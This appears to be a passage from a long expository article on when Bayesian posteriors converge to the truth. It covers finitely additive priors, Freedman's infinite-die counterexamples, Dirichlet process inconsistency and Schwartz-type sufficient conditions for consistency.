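Without countable additivity, convergence can fail but doesn't have to. In 2021 Nielsen published a paper intended to state exactly when finitely additive priors guarantee almost-uniform convergence. This means that for any ε above zero, one can exclude a single set of strings with probability below ε so that, for each degree of accuracy, some fixed number of observations is enough on all the remaining strings. Ordinary convergence with probability one allows the number of observations needed to grow without limit from one string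 to another. If the prior is countably additive, convergence with probability one implies almost-uniform convergence.

Nielsen's account had two conditions. Every event must be close in probability to one that finitely many observations decide. The moment when the agent's posterior first crosses a given threshold must also have a countably additive distribution, though other quantities need not. The raven scientist violates both. The posterior for "not all black" passes 90% only when an exception appears, and each possible moment for this has probability zero, but together they have probability one half.

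In September 2026, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe proved in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* that both conditions are necessary but not jointly sufficient. Nielsen chose the set to put aside after fixing the accuracy, but the definition of almost-uniform convergence requires one set that works for every accuracy. With countable additivity, one could put aside a set of probability below ε/2 for the first accuracy, ε/4 for the next and so on, and the union of these sets would have probability below ε. Without it, the union can have a much larger probability. Khan and colleagues constructed a prior that meets both conditions and converges with probability one, but not almost uniformly.

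They also gave a valid proof of another of Nielsen's claims, that uncountably many priors converge almost uniformly without being countably additive. Countable additivity is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Whether Nielsen's two conditions always ensure convergence with probability one remains open.

### Long but finite samples

Simon Huttegger has defended orthodox Bayesianism by appealing to the fact that no agent ever sees an endless string. In 2015 he proposed treating an infinite hypothesis as the same as any event that no finite number of observations could distinguish from it, relative to a background probability. Differences that appear only at infinity then have no empirical meaning. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) takes the opposite approach and describes the infinite in more detail. The number of tosses becomes ν, a number larger than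 every ordinary whole number, which can be handled rigorously with nonstandard analysis.

Ordinary convergence then splits into two properties. The stronger is that an agent's estimates come as close as one likes to the truth after an ordinary finite number of tosses. The weaker, called limited fluctuation, is that the estimates make at most finitely many noticeable jumps. Huttegger proves that estimates have limited fluctuation except in cases with infinitesimal probability. They approach the truth within ordinary finite samples only if the tosses beyond every ordinary number add no information about the question.

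The simplest example is the question of whether toss ν lands heads. An agent who thinks the coin is fair keeps its estimate at one half through every toss that anyone could reach, then jumps to the truth at toss ν. This agent can say, without giving up orthodox probability, that no reachable sample will bring its estimate near the truth. But whether a question is of this kind depends on the prior, and two agents may disagree about it. Huttegger's agents can be modest about questions they themselves consider out of reach, but they remain as confident as before about the rest.

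Brian Weatherson responds by letting an agent hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, which Huttegger regards as a more drastic revision. The theorems no longer guarantee that such an agent will be certain of success.

### The subjectivist's answer

A subjectivist can accept everything Belot proved and see no reason for Cara to change her prior. Her prior gives probability zero to the set of strings that flummox her, and to protect herself on them she would have to take probability from strings she thinks might occur. The topological standard by which the flummoxing strings are typical isn't one of her beliefs. If she comes to take a particular failure seriously, she can put it into her prior. Suppose she gives a probability of one in a thousand to the string with ones at exactly the powers of ten, and scales everything else down. After 20 digits of that string, her probability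 for the pattern is 99.9%.

Diaconis and Freedman accept this defence for a statistician with a sharply held prior, but deny that most statisticians have one. For example, a statistician who models coin tosses as independent and chooses a Beta prior for convenience gives probability zero to the share of heads never settling. Few who use such a prior have considered that possibility and judged it impossible. A statistician who finds that a zero came from convenience may have good reason to reconsider the prior.

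The defence also undermines the hope that the theorems show priors to be harmless. If Cara may disregard failures that her prior excludes, someone whose prior doesn't exclude them may expect her to fail, and her certainty of success gives that person no reason to trust her. A subjectivist who answers Belot in this way has to concede that the theorems can't rebut an outsider's charge that Cara's prior was arbitrary. They can still show that her method of learning, unlike the raven scientist's, doesn't fail by its user's own standards.

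### Judging priors by the posteriors they lead to

Lin rejects the subjectivist assumption that coherence is the only requirement on a prior. On his view, some norms apply directly to posteriors, and because conditioning links posteriors to priors, these norms also restrict the priors an agent may start with. David Freedman and Rudolf Carnap both proposed norms of this sort in 1963. Abner Shimony proposed another in 1970, the norm of open-mindedness, which requires that for every hypothesis the agent takes seriously, some possible evidence would make it more likely than not.

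This is different from requiring a positive prior for every possibility. That requirement would rule out Ada's even spread over the chances from 0 to 1, which gives each exact value probability 0. It is also too weak if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. Suppose the raven scientist gives probability 1/2ⁿ to the first exception being raven n, and an infinitesimal probability to there being none. Black ravens raise the probability of "all black", but after any finite number of them it is still infinitesimal, so the scientist would never come to favour it.

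Lin's preferred norm is convergence itself. In the raven problem, the posterior for the true answer must tend to 1 in every world that the background assumptions allow, including worlds to which the agent gives probability zero. This avoids the complaint that the agent is marking its own work. It also reverses the usual order of proof. Let p be the prior probability that all ravens are black and qₙ the probability that the first exception is raven n. After n black ravens, the posterior for "all black" is

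p / (1 − q₁ − q₂ − … − qₙ)

If all ravens are black, this probability tends to 1 only if p and all the q's add up to 1. Requiring convergence therefore implies countable additivity over these possibilities, whereas the traditional theorems assume countable additivity to prove convergence. A Bayesian who agrees with Lin would reject the modest scientist's prior because that scientist might never learn the answer.

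Belot's results limit what such a norm can require. The raven scientist can succeed in every world because a single exception settles the question for good. No prior can succeed on every string for Cara's question, so every agent would violate a norm that required it. Lin therefore makes the requirement depend on the question and its background assumptions. Critics of Bayesianism must also concede that Cara fails because her question is difficult, since no other method can succeed on every string either. They can still object to her confidence, but in doing so they offer her no better way to answer the question.

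## Priors that lead to the wrong answer with unlimited data

For an ordinary die, as for a coin, the posterior converges to the truth if the truth lies in the support of the prior, as Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963). *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) shows that if the members of a group all give at least some fixed amount of prior probability to every reasonable region, their posteriors for a k-sided die all end up close to the observed share of throws for each side. This holds for every possible sequence of throws, with no exceptional set of probability zero. Neither result carries over to a die with infinitely many faces.

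### A die with infinitely many faces

Suppose each roll of the die gives the number of tosses a coin needs to land heads for the first time, which can be any whole number from 1 upwards. If the coin lands heads a quarter of the time, face k has probability ¼ × (¾)ᵏ⁻¹, which is the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. An agent that doesn't know how the die works has to estimate a probability for each of infinitely many faces, but after any number of rolls it has seen only finitely many of them. Freedman traced the trouble to priors with "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails", where the tails are the high-numbered faces.

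With six faces, evidence builds up slowly against a hypothesis whose probabilities nearly match the true ones, so it takes longer to rule out than hypotheses that are further away. With infinitely many faces, a hypothesis can match the truth to within a third of a percent on each of the first twenty faces and give every later face probability zero. A roll above 20, which happens about once in 315 rolls, then refutes it. A neighbourhood of the truth contains all the distributions that nearly agree with it on some finite set of faces. A prior can give positive probability to every such neighbourhood and still consist entirely of hypotheses that the data will refute or count heavily against.

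Freedman built a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. But when that distribution generates the data, the posterior converges with probability one to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

A simpler prior than Freedman's has the same effect. Suppose Dora gives probability one half to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. She spreads the other half over truncated versions of the truth. Version m removes every face above m and scales up the probabilities of the rest, and she gives it a prior probability proportional to exp(−2ᵐ). As m grows, the versions approach the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

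Each roll lowers the likelihood of parameter 3/4, relative to the truth, by an average factor of 9, or about 10⁹⁵ over 100 rolls. But the highest face in 100 rolls is typically about 18, which eliminates every version below 18. Dora's prior gave the remaining versions a total probability of less than 1 in 10¹¹³⁰⁰⁰, so a factor of 10⁹⁵ in their favour makes no difference. With more rolls, the highest face keeps rising, and the prior weights of the surviving versions fall far faster than the likelihood of parameter 3/4, so Dora becomes certain of the wrong answer.

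If she had given version m a weight proportional to 1/2ᵐ, the versions that survived the same 100 rolls would have started with a weight of about 1 in 131,000. The factor of 10⁹⁵ would then have led her to the right answer. Before the first roll, either figure looks like a minor detail about unlikely hypotheses.

Freedman's own construction uses two infinite sequences of distributions, one approaching the truth and the other approaching the wrong answer. As *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* explains, the posterior moves further along both sequences as data accumulate, but the prior weights on the first shrink so fast that the second ends up with all the probability. The method works for any wrong answer, provided that infinitely many faces have a positive chance of coming up. The wrong answer can even be a list of probabilities that sum to less than one.

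### How rare consistency is

Dora's prior contains truncations of the true distribution, so its designer had to know the truth. Critics made the same complaint about Freedman's example and dismissed it as contrived bad luck. In 1965 Freedman answered with a theorem about all priors on an infinite die. The pairs of a prior and a true distribution for which the posterior converges to the truth form a meagre set, which is small in the topological sense that Belot uses. For a typical pair, the posterior never settles. For any open region of distributions, there are arbitrarily large sample sizes at which the agent's posterior probability for that region averages nearly 1.

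The proof starts with priors that contain finitely many hypotheses, only one of which, Q, gives every face a positive probability. Suppose the true die can land on any face but does not follow Q. Each of the other hypotheses rules out a face that the die eventually lands on, and once the data have eliminated them all, the agent gives Q probability 1. Priors of this kind lie arbitrarily close to every prior, because one can approximate any prior by a finite list of hypotheses, change each one to rule out a remote face, and add Q with a tiny weight. A prior close enough to one of these will also put nearly all its posterior probability near Q at some sample size. Since this holds for many different choices of Q, an agent with a typical prior becomes nearly certain that the truth is near one Q at some sample sizes and near another at others.

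None of this contradicts Doob's theorem, since each prior assigns probability zero to the cases where it fails. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* argues that the rarity theorem justifies only the conclusion that a useful guarantee needs some further condition on the prior.

Freedman also supplied priors that succeed for every true distribution on the whole numbers. One such prior comes from breaking a stick of length 1 at a uniformly random point. The length of the piece broken off is the probability of face 1, breaking the remainder in the same way gives the probability of face 2, and so on. An agent with firm opinions about the first 50 faces can keep them and use stick-breaking only for the rest. Consistent priors are topologically rare, but as Diaconis and Freedman point out, this method lets one approximate any prior by a consistent one. That is a reason not to treat the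 theorem as an estimate of how often statisticians go wrong.

### The Dirichlet process

Thomas Ferguson introduced the Dirichlet process in 1973 as a prior over probability distributions. Its parameters are a distribution H, the prior guess, and a positive number α, the concentration. A random distribution P follows the process if, however one divides the possible observations into finitely many sets A₁, …, Aₘ, the probabilities P(A₁), …, P(Aₘ) have a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αH(A₁), …, αH(Aₘ). With two sets, the Dirichlet distribution is a Beta distribution. Ben's Beta(20,80) prior is the case where H gives heads a probability of 0.2 and α is 100.

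Conditioning on N observations gives another Dirichlet process, with concentration α + N and a new centre:

α/(α + N) × H + N/(α + N) × (the observed distribution)

The concentration acts as the number of imaginary observations behind the guess. If α is fixed, the weight of the guess falls towards zero, as Ben's did, and the posterior converges to the true distribution.

A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete with probability one, even when H is a smooth curve. It places all its probability on a countable set of values, so two observations from it can be exactly equal. Yet if H covers the whole line, the process gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every distribution on the line, including the continuous ones, so it rules nothing out by the usual standard of open-mindedness.

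### Finding the centre of a symmetric distribution

Diaconis and Freedman examined a use of this prior that Dalal, a practising statistician, proposed in 1979. Suppose each measurement is X = θ + ε, where θ is an unknown centre and the errors ε have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. Dalal suggested combining a prior for θ with a Dirichlet process for the error distribution, averaged with its mirror image to make it symmetric. Diaconis and Freedman gave θ a standard normal prior and used the Cauchy distribution as the base, which is the prior guess about the errors. The Cauchy density, proportional to 1/(1 + x²), is bell-shaped with tails so heavy that the distribution has no mean.

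If the true errors have a continuous density, no two measurements coincide, and the posterior for θ has two parts. One consists of lumps of probability at the midpoints between pairs of measurements, because this prior allows two errors to be exact mirror images, which would put the centre halfway between the two measurements. The other is a smooth curve, exactly the posterior of someone who knows that the errors follow the Cauchy distribution. For some true densities, the smooth part dominates as the data accumulate, so the agent ends up reasoning as if the Cauchy guess were correct, even though its prior was meant to leave the shape of the errors open.

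Their heuristic argument shows why this can go wrong. Let the true centre be 0 and let every measurement be either a or −a, with equal chances, where a is greater than 1. Under the Cauchy assumption, the log likelihood of a candidate centre θ falls with each observation by an average of

L(θ) = ½ log[1 + (a − θ)²] + ½ log[1 + (a + θ)²]

plus a constant. Combining the logarithms gives

L(θ) = ½ log[(1 + a² + θ²)² − 4a²θ²]

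This expression is lowest where θ² = a² − 1, so the best candidates are √(a² − 1) and −√(a² − 1), where the loss L is log(2a). At the true centre, 0, L has a local maximum of log(1 + a²).

For a = 2, the best-fitting centres are 1.73 and −1.73. The average loss is 1.61 at the true centre, 0, and 1.39 at either wrong one, so each observation adds about 0.22 on average to the log odds in favour of a wrong centre. That multiplies the odds by about 1.25 per observation, or by about five billion over 100 observations. With the centre at 0, every measurement has an error of 2. With the centre at 1.73, half of the errors are only 0.27 and the other half are 3.73, but the heavy tails of the Cauchy distribution mean that the large errors add relatively little loss. If the base were a normal distribution, the loss would grow with the square of the error and the best centre would be 0.

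The posterior keeps switching between the two wrong centres, and the agent spends long periods almost certain of one before becoming almost certain of the other. Each measurement at 2 multiplies the odds of 1.73 against −1.73 by about 14, and each measurement at −2 divides them by 14, so a surplus of two measurements on one side produces odds of nearly 200 to 1. The surplus behaves like a random walk, which typically reaches about 100 after 10,000 observations but returns to zero infinitely often.

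Measurements that take only two values would repeat, which would change the posterior, so Diaconis and Freedman smooth the two points into a density with three peaks, the highest at 0. The density is symmetric and infinitely differentiable, and it vanishes outside a bounded interval. For large samples, the estimate is close to some value γ or to −γ, each with probability about one half. The sample mean and the sample median, by contrast, both converge to the true centre. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986) gives the full proofs. The failure requires both the heavy-tailed base and an unfavourable true density. Diaconis and Freedman argue that, with the Cauchy base, the estimate does converge if the true density has only one peak.

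Yao (2019), in *The second coming of Cauchy*, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar example. Yao objects that when the data form two clusters, the posterior under a normal base settles halfway between them, where there are hardly any data. This is a fair objection to summarising two clusters with a single bell curve, but Diaconis and Freedman's agent is trying to find the centre of symmetry, which it could have found by averaging the data.

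### A guess that never fades

Under a Dirichlet prior with a fixed concentration, the posterior converges to the true distribution. Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that adding a single extra hypothesis to a Dirichlet prior on the whole numbers, or mixing infinitely many Dirichlet priors, can prevent this convergence. Mixtures still converge to the true distribution if their concentrations stay below some fixed bound.

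The simplest failure of this kind uses continuous data. An agent guesses that the data come from a continuous distribution H. It gives probability one half to the guess being exactly right and one half to a Dirichlet process with concentration 1 centered on H. The probability that n observations are all different is 1 under exact H and 1/n! under the Dirichlet process. Distinct values count as independent draws from H under both hypotheses, so only the absence of repeats affects the odds. After ten distinct observations, the odds are 3.6 million to 1 that the guess is exactly right, whatever continuous distribution the data come from. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, credits this case to a 1992 paper by Ferguson and two co-authors, and grants that its prior may look contrived.

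Linero's own example is harder to dismiss. Emil has a guess H about the distribution of some continuous measurement but is unsure how many observations it is worth. He therefore puts a prior on the concentration and lets the data inform him. If all N observations are different, the likelihood of a concentration α is

α/α × α/(α + 1) × … × α/(α + N − 1)

which increases with α. Among 100 observations, the probability of no ties is about 10⁻¹⁵⁸ if the concentration is 1, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ if it is 100, and 61% if it is 10,000. Every new value without a tie is evidence for a larger concentration, and a larger concentration gives more weight to the guess.

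The absence of ties misleads Emil because it is the only evidence about α in his model. If his guess H is badly wrong, the measurements will cluster where H has little probability, and an onlooker would conclude that the guess deserves little weight. In Emil's model, however, two values that differ in the tenth decimal place are as unrelated as two values at opposite ends of the scale, and every distinct value is a fresh draw from H whatever α is. The clustering therefore lowers the likelihood of every value of α by the same factor, which cancels when Emil updates his beliefs about α. Real instruments round their readings, so ties eventually appear, but if the rounding is fine enough, they may take longer to appear than any study lasts.

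Since the likelihood always favours a larger α, only Emil's prior can hold it back, and the result depends on how fast that prior falls for large α. Write t for α/N. For large N, the log likelihood is approximately −N[(1 + t) log(1 + 1/t) − 1]. An exponential prior with rate c contributes −cNt, which also grows in proportion to N. The two forces balance where

1/t − log(1 + 1/t) = c

For c = 1, the solution is t ≈ 0.466. At the posterior centre, the guess has a weight of t/(1 + t), or about 32%, and the observed distribution has the other 68%. These weights stay the same as N grows because t does. A half-normal prior falls faster than any exponential and eventually overwhelms the likelihood, while a half-Cauchy prior falls so slowly that it has almost no effect.

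| Prior on the concentration | Most probable concentration after N observations | Weight of the guess at N = 10,000 | Weight of the guess in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 (light tail) | about √N | 1% | 0% |
| Exponential, rate 1 | about 0.466N | 32% | 32% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 (heavy tail) | about N²/4 | 99.96% | 100% |

Linero proves that these limits hold for the whole posterior, not just for the most probable concentration. With a light tail, Emil reaches the truth. With an exponential tail, he becomes certain of a fixed mixture of the truth and his guess, and with a heavy tail, he becomes certain of his guess alone.

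Even if the exponential prior has a mean of only 0.1, so that Emil expects his guess to count for a tenth of an observation, the guess keeps about 7% of the weight forever. If the mean is 10, it keeps about 66%.

The error also leads Emil to make bad bets. Suppose H is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the measurements really have mean 5 and the same standard deviation. About 0.6% of them fall below 2.5. With the exponential prior of rate 1, Emil's probability that the next measurement will fall below 2.5 tends to 32%, and it is still there after a million observations, only about 6,000 of which were below 2.5. He would therefore pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next measurement falls below 2.5, although the ticket is worth 0.6 cents on average. Unlike Ben, whose losses from his prior stopped once he had seen enough tosses, Emil will keep losing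 money for as long as anyone offers him the ticket.

### Whether anyone would use such priors

Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to answer the 1963 example by saying nobody would ever use a prior like that, and they concede that Freedman designed it to fail. But the location prior came from the statistical literature, and a Dirichlet prior with one extra hypothesis resembles the priors that Harold Jeffreys recommended for testing hypotheses. Linero came across the runaway concentration while reviewing the work of an analyst who had many related distributions to estimate and wanted to express ignorance about how strongly to pull them towards a common guess. Linero thinks it is sensible to learn the concentration from data, but recommends choosing the value that best predicts observations left out of the calculation, instead of learning it by conditioning.

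*On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (Bariletto and Walker, 2025) makes the best recent case that such failures are artificial. It studies priors that meet Schwartz's condition, which requires positive prior probability for hypotheses with arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In the limit, an agent with such a prior learns the right probabilities for ordinary intervals, but it might still get the density wrong, for example by settling on a jagged curve that averages out to a smooth one. Andrew Barron devised the only known example of this in 1988.

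In Barron's example, the true density is uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior probability goes to densities that split this range into many tiny intervals and equal 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Some of these densities equal 2 at all n observed points, so they make the data 2ⁿ times as probable as the true density does. As data accumulate, the posterior probability of these densities returns to nearly 1 infinitely often. Bariletto and Walker show that the same prior leads to the right answer if any other density in the model is the true one. They also prove that, in a broad class of models, this kind of failure requires the prior probability of the overfitting densities to match the rate at which their likelihood grows, which nobody could arrange without knowing the true density.

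Their argument doesn't apply to Dalal's prior or Emil's, because neither meets Schwartz's condition when the data are continuous. Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so it gives almost every possible measurement probability zero. Linero wrote up the example partly because people who knew of the older counterexamples tended to assume that failure occurs only in contrived cases.

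Modest changes often cure the problem, which counts in the Bayesians' favour. Chae (2015), in *The Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Models with Symmetric Error*, calls the failing location prior a careless choice. Chae proves that in the same problem a Dirichlet process mixture of normal curves, which blurs each discrete value into a smooth bump, gives estimates of the centre that are as precise in large samples as those of any regular method. Such mixtures also remove Emil's difficulty. But a prior that answers one question correctly can fail on another. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013) proves that when the data come from a single normal distribution, the posterior probability of exactly one component under a standard mixture prior does not converge to 1.

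### Whether the truth was outside the prior's reach

A second defence is that a Bayesian shouldn't expect to find a truth that the prior excludes, and Dalal's prior excludes continuous densities because the Dirichlet process produces only discrete distributions. Diaconis and Freedman reply first that the density is in the prior's support, since every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. Their broader reply is that a Dirichlet process gives probability zero to each particular distribution. Whenever a prior fails to recover some truth, one can therefore always find a property that separates that truth from a set with prior probability one.

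Giving the truth probability zero can't be the cause of the failure, since it didn't stop Ada from converging to a chance of exactly 0.6. A Dirichlet process with a fixed concentration gives probability zero to the set of all continuous distributions and still converges to each of them. Linero regards a prior that produces only discrete distributions as a poor match for continuous data, and this mismatch explains why the absence of ties affects Emil so much. But an agent couldn't tell from the mismatch alone which priors on the concentration would lead to the truth and which to the guess.

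The subjectivist's defence of Cara doesn't cover Emil, because he chose his exponential prior to express uncertainty and a half-normal one would have served him as well. To catch the unintended effects of such choices, Diaconis and Freedman recommend the "what if" method. Before using a prior, the statistician invents data sets, computes the posterior for each and asks whether it would be an acceptable opinion to hold after seeing those data. They also calculate that a small change in the prior makes the most difference for data that are far more probable under the best-fitting hypothesis than under the prior as a whole, so these are the data to try. A statistician who tried three-peaked data on Dalal's prior would see the posterior swing between two wrong centres and would have reason to revise the prior.

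If a prior fails at a few known distributions, the statistician can give each of them positive probability, which guarantees convergence there. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* warns that this can destroy consistency at other distributions, as the extra hypothesis does in Freedman and Diaconis's example. It adds that a strict subjectivist would never change a prior just to get convergence, though the failure might help them notice that the prior they wrote down was not the one they held.

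Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, leave the prior alone and change the rule for updating. Conditioning is equivalent to choosing the distribution over hypotheses that minimises

n × (average loss on the data) + (divergence from the prior)

where the loss is the negative log likelihood per observation and the divergence is Kullback–Leibler. That divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to something the prior excludes. Mildner and colleagues replace it with a bounded measure such as total variation distance. The penalty for departing from the prior then can't exceed a fixed amount, while the loss term keeps growing with n. Under conditions on the loss, the result concentrates on the best-fitting hypotheses whatever the prior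 was. An agent that adopted this rule would escape its prior in the long run, but it would no longer be updating by Bayes' theorem.

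## What guarantees convergence, and how slow it can be

In 1965, Freedman published the theorem that consistent priors are rare. The same year, Lorraine Schwartz published a condition on the prior that guarantees that an agent updating by Bayes' theorem will converge to the truth. Most later guarantees build on her condition.

### Enough prior probability near the truth

Schwartz measured how close a hypothesis is to the truth by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Savage called information, with an integral replacing the sum when the data are continuous. The divergence K of a hypothesis from the truth is how far its log likelihood falls below the truth's, on average, per observation. The truth lies in the Kullback–Leibler support of a prior if, for every δ above zero, the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses with K below δ.

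Dora's prior for the infinite die fails this condition. Her truncated distributions rule out faces that the die can show, so their divergence from the truth is infinite. Her only other hypothesis, the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, has a divergence of log 9, or about 2.2. Her prior therefore gives probability zero to the set of distributions with divergence below log 9.

The theorem also needs tests. A test is a rule that looks at the first n observations and either accepts or rejects the true distribution. Let U be a neighbourhood of the truth. For independent observations, *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* states the theorem with two conditions:

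- The truth lies in the Kullback–Leibler support of the prior.
- Some sequence of tests has a vanishing probability of rejecting the truth when it holds. The largest probability of accepting it when the data come from a distribution outside U must vanish too.

The posterior probability of U then tends to 1 with probability one under the true distribution rather than the agent's prior, so Glymour and Earman's complaint about Doob's theorem does not apply to this one.

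In the proof, the posterior probability of everything outside U is a fraction. Let Rₙ(p) be the likelihood of p after n observations divided by the likelihood of the truth. The denominator is the average of Rₙ(p) over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The numerator is the same average with Rₙ(p) replaced by zero for every hypothesis in U.

1. For a hypothesis with K below δ, the law of large numbers keeps Rₙ above e⁻ⁿᵟ in the long run. These hypotheses have positive prior probability, so the denominator eventually stays above e⁻²ⁿᵟ. Since δ can be as small as one likes, the denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential.
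2. If tests with vanishing errors exist, so do tests with exponentially small errors, because one can split the data into blocks, test each block and take a vote. Averaging Rₙ(p) under the truth, over the data sets that a test accepts, gives exactly the probability that p assigns to acceptance. Outside U this is at most e⁻ⁿᶜ for some positive c. The numerator therefore shrinks exponentially, apart from data sets that the test rejects, and with probability one these stop occurring.
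3. Choosing δ small compared with c sends the fraction to zero.

Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dora converges to the truth if she gives her truncated versions weights proportional to 1/2ᵐ, even though that prior also gives probability zero to everything with K below 2.2. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* gives an example from ordinary statistics, in which measurements fall in an interval of known width but unknown position. Moving the interval at all makes the divergence infinite, so no prior can meet the condition, but the posterior still converges to the true position.

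### Keeping the prior from fitting noise

Whether tests exist depends on what the agent wants to learn. The agent can test a claim about the probability of an interval by comparing the claimed probability with the share of observations that fall in the interval. Schwartz's first condition alone is therefore enough for learning the probabilities of intervals. Learning the whole density is harder, because a sufficiently jagged density can fit any finite sample.

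*The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) gives conditions for learning the density in Hellinger distance, which is the square root of ∫(√p − √q)². The conditions keep the requirement about Kullback–Leibler support and add a limit on complexity. For each n, the prior probability outside some set of hypotheses must be exponentially small in n, and at most eᶜⁿ brackets must be enough to cover all the densities inside the set. A bracket is a function that lies above the densities it covers and has a total area only slightly over 1. The constant c must be small compared with the square of the accuracy sought.

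The brackets replace infinitely many hypotheses with finitely many. Each bracket far from the truth has an exponentially small chance of fitting the data well, and if there are few enough of them, the chance that any does is also exponentially small. Barron's example of densities that jump up at every observed point breaks this condition. In the version that Barron and colleagues analyse, the densities with 2N² intervals have a total prior weight proportional to 1/N². To leave out only an exponentially small weight, the set of densities covered by brackets would have to include values of N that grow exponentially with n, which would require far too many brackets.

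Tail-free priors can ensure convergence in a different way. An agent with such a prior divides the range of possible observations in two, then divides each part in two, and so on, with an independent prior for how each part's probability splits. The agent learns about each split as it would about a coin's bias, unaffected by how observations divide further down the tree. It therefore learns the probability of every interval in the tree, provided its prior rules out no value for any split. The Dirichlet process and Freedman's stick-breaking prior are both tail-free. Adding one extra hypothesis to a Dirichlet prior makes the splits dependent, which is how the addition could do harm.

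To learn the density as well, the agent has to expect deeper splits to be nearly even. A Pólya tree is a tail-free prior built from successive halvings. Barron and colleagues show that if each split at level k has a Beta(8ᵏ, 8ᵏ) prior, the agent converges in Hellinger distance to any density with a finite divergence from the prior's average density. But the result doesn't limit how long this takes. At level 10, each split divides an interval 1/512 as wide as the whole range, and its prior counts as much as about 2.1 billion observations in that interval. With data spread evenly over the range, the agent would need about 1.1 trillion observations in total for the evidence about such a split to weigh as much as the prior.

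Dirichlet process mixtures of normal curves succeed because they smooth discrete distributions. A discrete distribution has infinite divergence from a continuous truth, but the smoothed densities can come arbitrarily close to a wide range of truths. A mixture can overfit by putting a spike on every observation, but this requires extremely narrow curves, so the agent can avoid it by giving very narrow curves little enough prior probability.

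### Regression with proper and flat priors

How complex a prior can be without preventing convergence depends on seemingly minor details. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) imagined a study that records infinitely many yes-or-no facts about each subject and one numerical response. The response is normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean that may depend on the facts. "Theory k" holds that only the first k facts matter, so the mean takes 2ᵏ values, one for each pattern of those facts. The agent gives positive weight to infinitely many of these theories. At stage n the study has 2ⁿ subjects, one for each pattern of the first n facts.

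If the agent's prior makes the means independent standard normals under each theory, the posterior converges to the truth for every mean function with a finite average square. This holds however slowly the theory weights fall, as long as their sum is finite. If only the first k facts matter and theory k has positive weight, the agent also becomes certain that no later fact matters.

Flat priors, which treat all real numbers as equally plausible, lead to the opposite result. Statisticians often use them in Bayes' theorem to express ignorance, although they aren't probability distributions because their total is infinite. With flat priors, the agent fails for every possible truth unless the theory weights fall extremely fast. Weights of 1/k², 1/2ᵏ and even 1/k! fall too slowly.

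Theory 10 with 1,024 subjects illustrates the reason. It gives each subject a separate mean, and under a flat prior the predictive density of any response is the area under a normal curve, which is 1. The true density has a geometric mean of only 1/√(2πe), or about 0.24. Theory 10 therefore gains a factor of about 4.13 per subject over the truth, or 10⁶³¹ over the whole study. An agent that accepts it estimates each subject's mean from a single response, so the noise never averages out.

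With a standard normal prior, theory 10 predicts that each response has variance 2. If every true mean is 0, this prediction loses a factor of about 1.10 in likelihood per subject, or about 10⁴³ over 1,024 subjects. The simple theory 0 loses only a small factor because the common mean is unknown, so the data strongly favor it over theory 10.

Proper priors don't always guarantee convergence either. Diaconis and Freedman recall their earlier results for responses that are 0 or 1, with a uniform prior on each chance. The agent converges to every truth except possibly one, that every subject has a chance of exactly one half. A single toss of a coin whose chance is uniformly random has the same distribution as a toss of a fair coin. A theory with a separate chance for each subject therefore predicts the data exactly as well as the truth does, while theory 0 predicts slightly less well because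 its common chance has to be estimated from the data. With about a million subjects, evenly split between 0s and 1s, theory weights of 1/(k + 1)² leave the agent favouring theories with one parameter per subject over theory 0 by about 40 to 1. With weights of 1/2ᵏ, it favours theory 0 over them by about 600 to 1.

In *Consistency of Bayes Estimators of a Binary Regression Function* (2006), Coram and Lalley studied priors over step functions whose steps can occur anywhere between 0 and 1. They proved that these priors also converge to every truth except possibly the constant function one half. To meet the 1999 conditions, such a prior would have to give functions with m or more steps a total probability of at most m⁻ᶜᵐ for some positive C. They object that this requirement excludes many useful priors that do converge, and that it may lead agents to favour functions with too few steps.

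### Whether an agent can know that its prior qualifies

An agent can know that its posterior will converge to the truth without knowing what the truth is. With the Pólya tree prior, the posterior converges to the true density whenever that density has a finite divergence from the prior's average. If that average is uniform between 0 and 1, every bounded density on that range qualifies. The agent can prove this before seeing any data, and so can someone who distrusts the agent's prior but accepts that the observations are independent and have a bounded density. This partly answers the outsider who saw no reason to trust Cara's certainty.

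Data can't establish the remaining assumptions. After n observations with no repeats, the true distribution might still put probability 1/n² on one exact value. It would then have no density, and the theorem about densities wouldn't apply. The agent also has to assume that its observations are independent. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) extends the theory to Markov processes and some time series, but the agent would then have to assume that its data belong to one of these classes.

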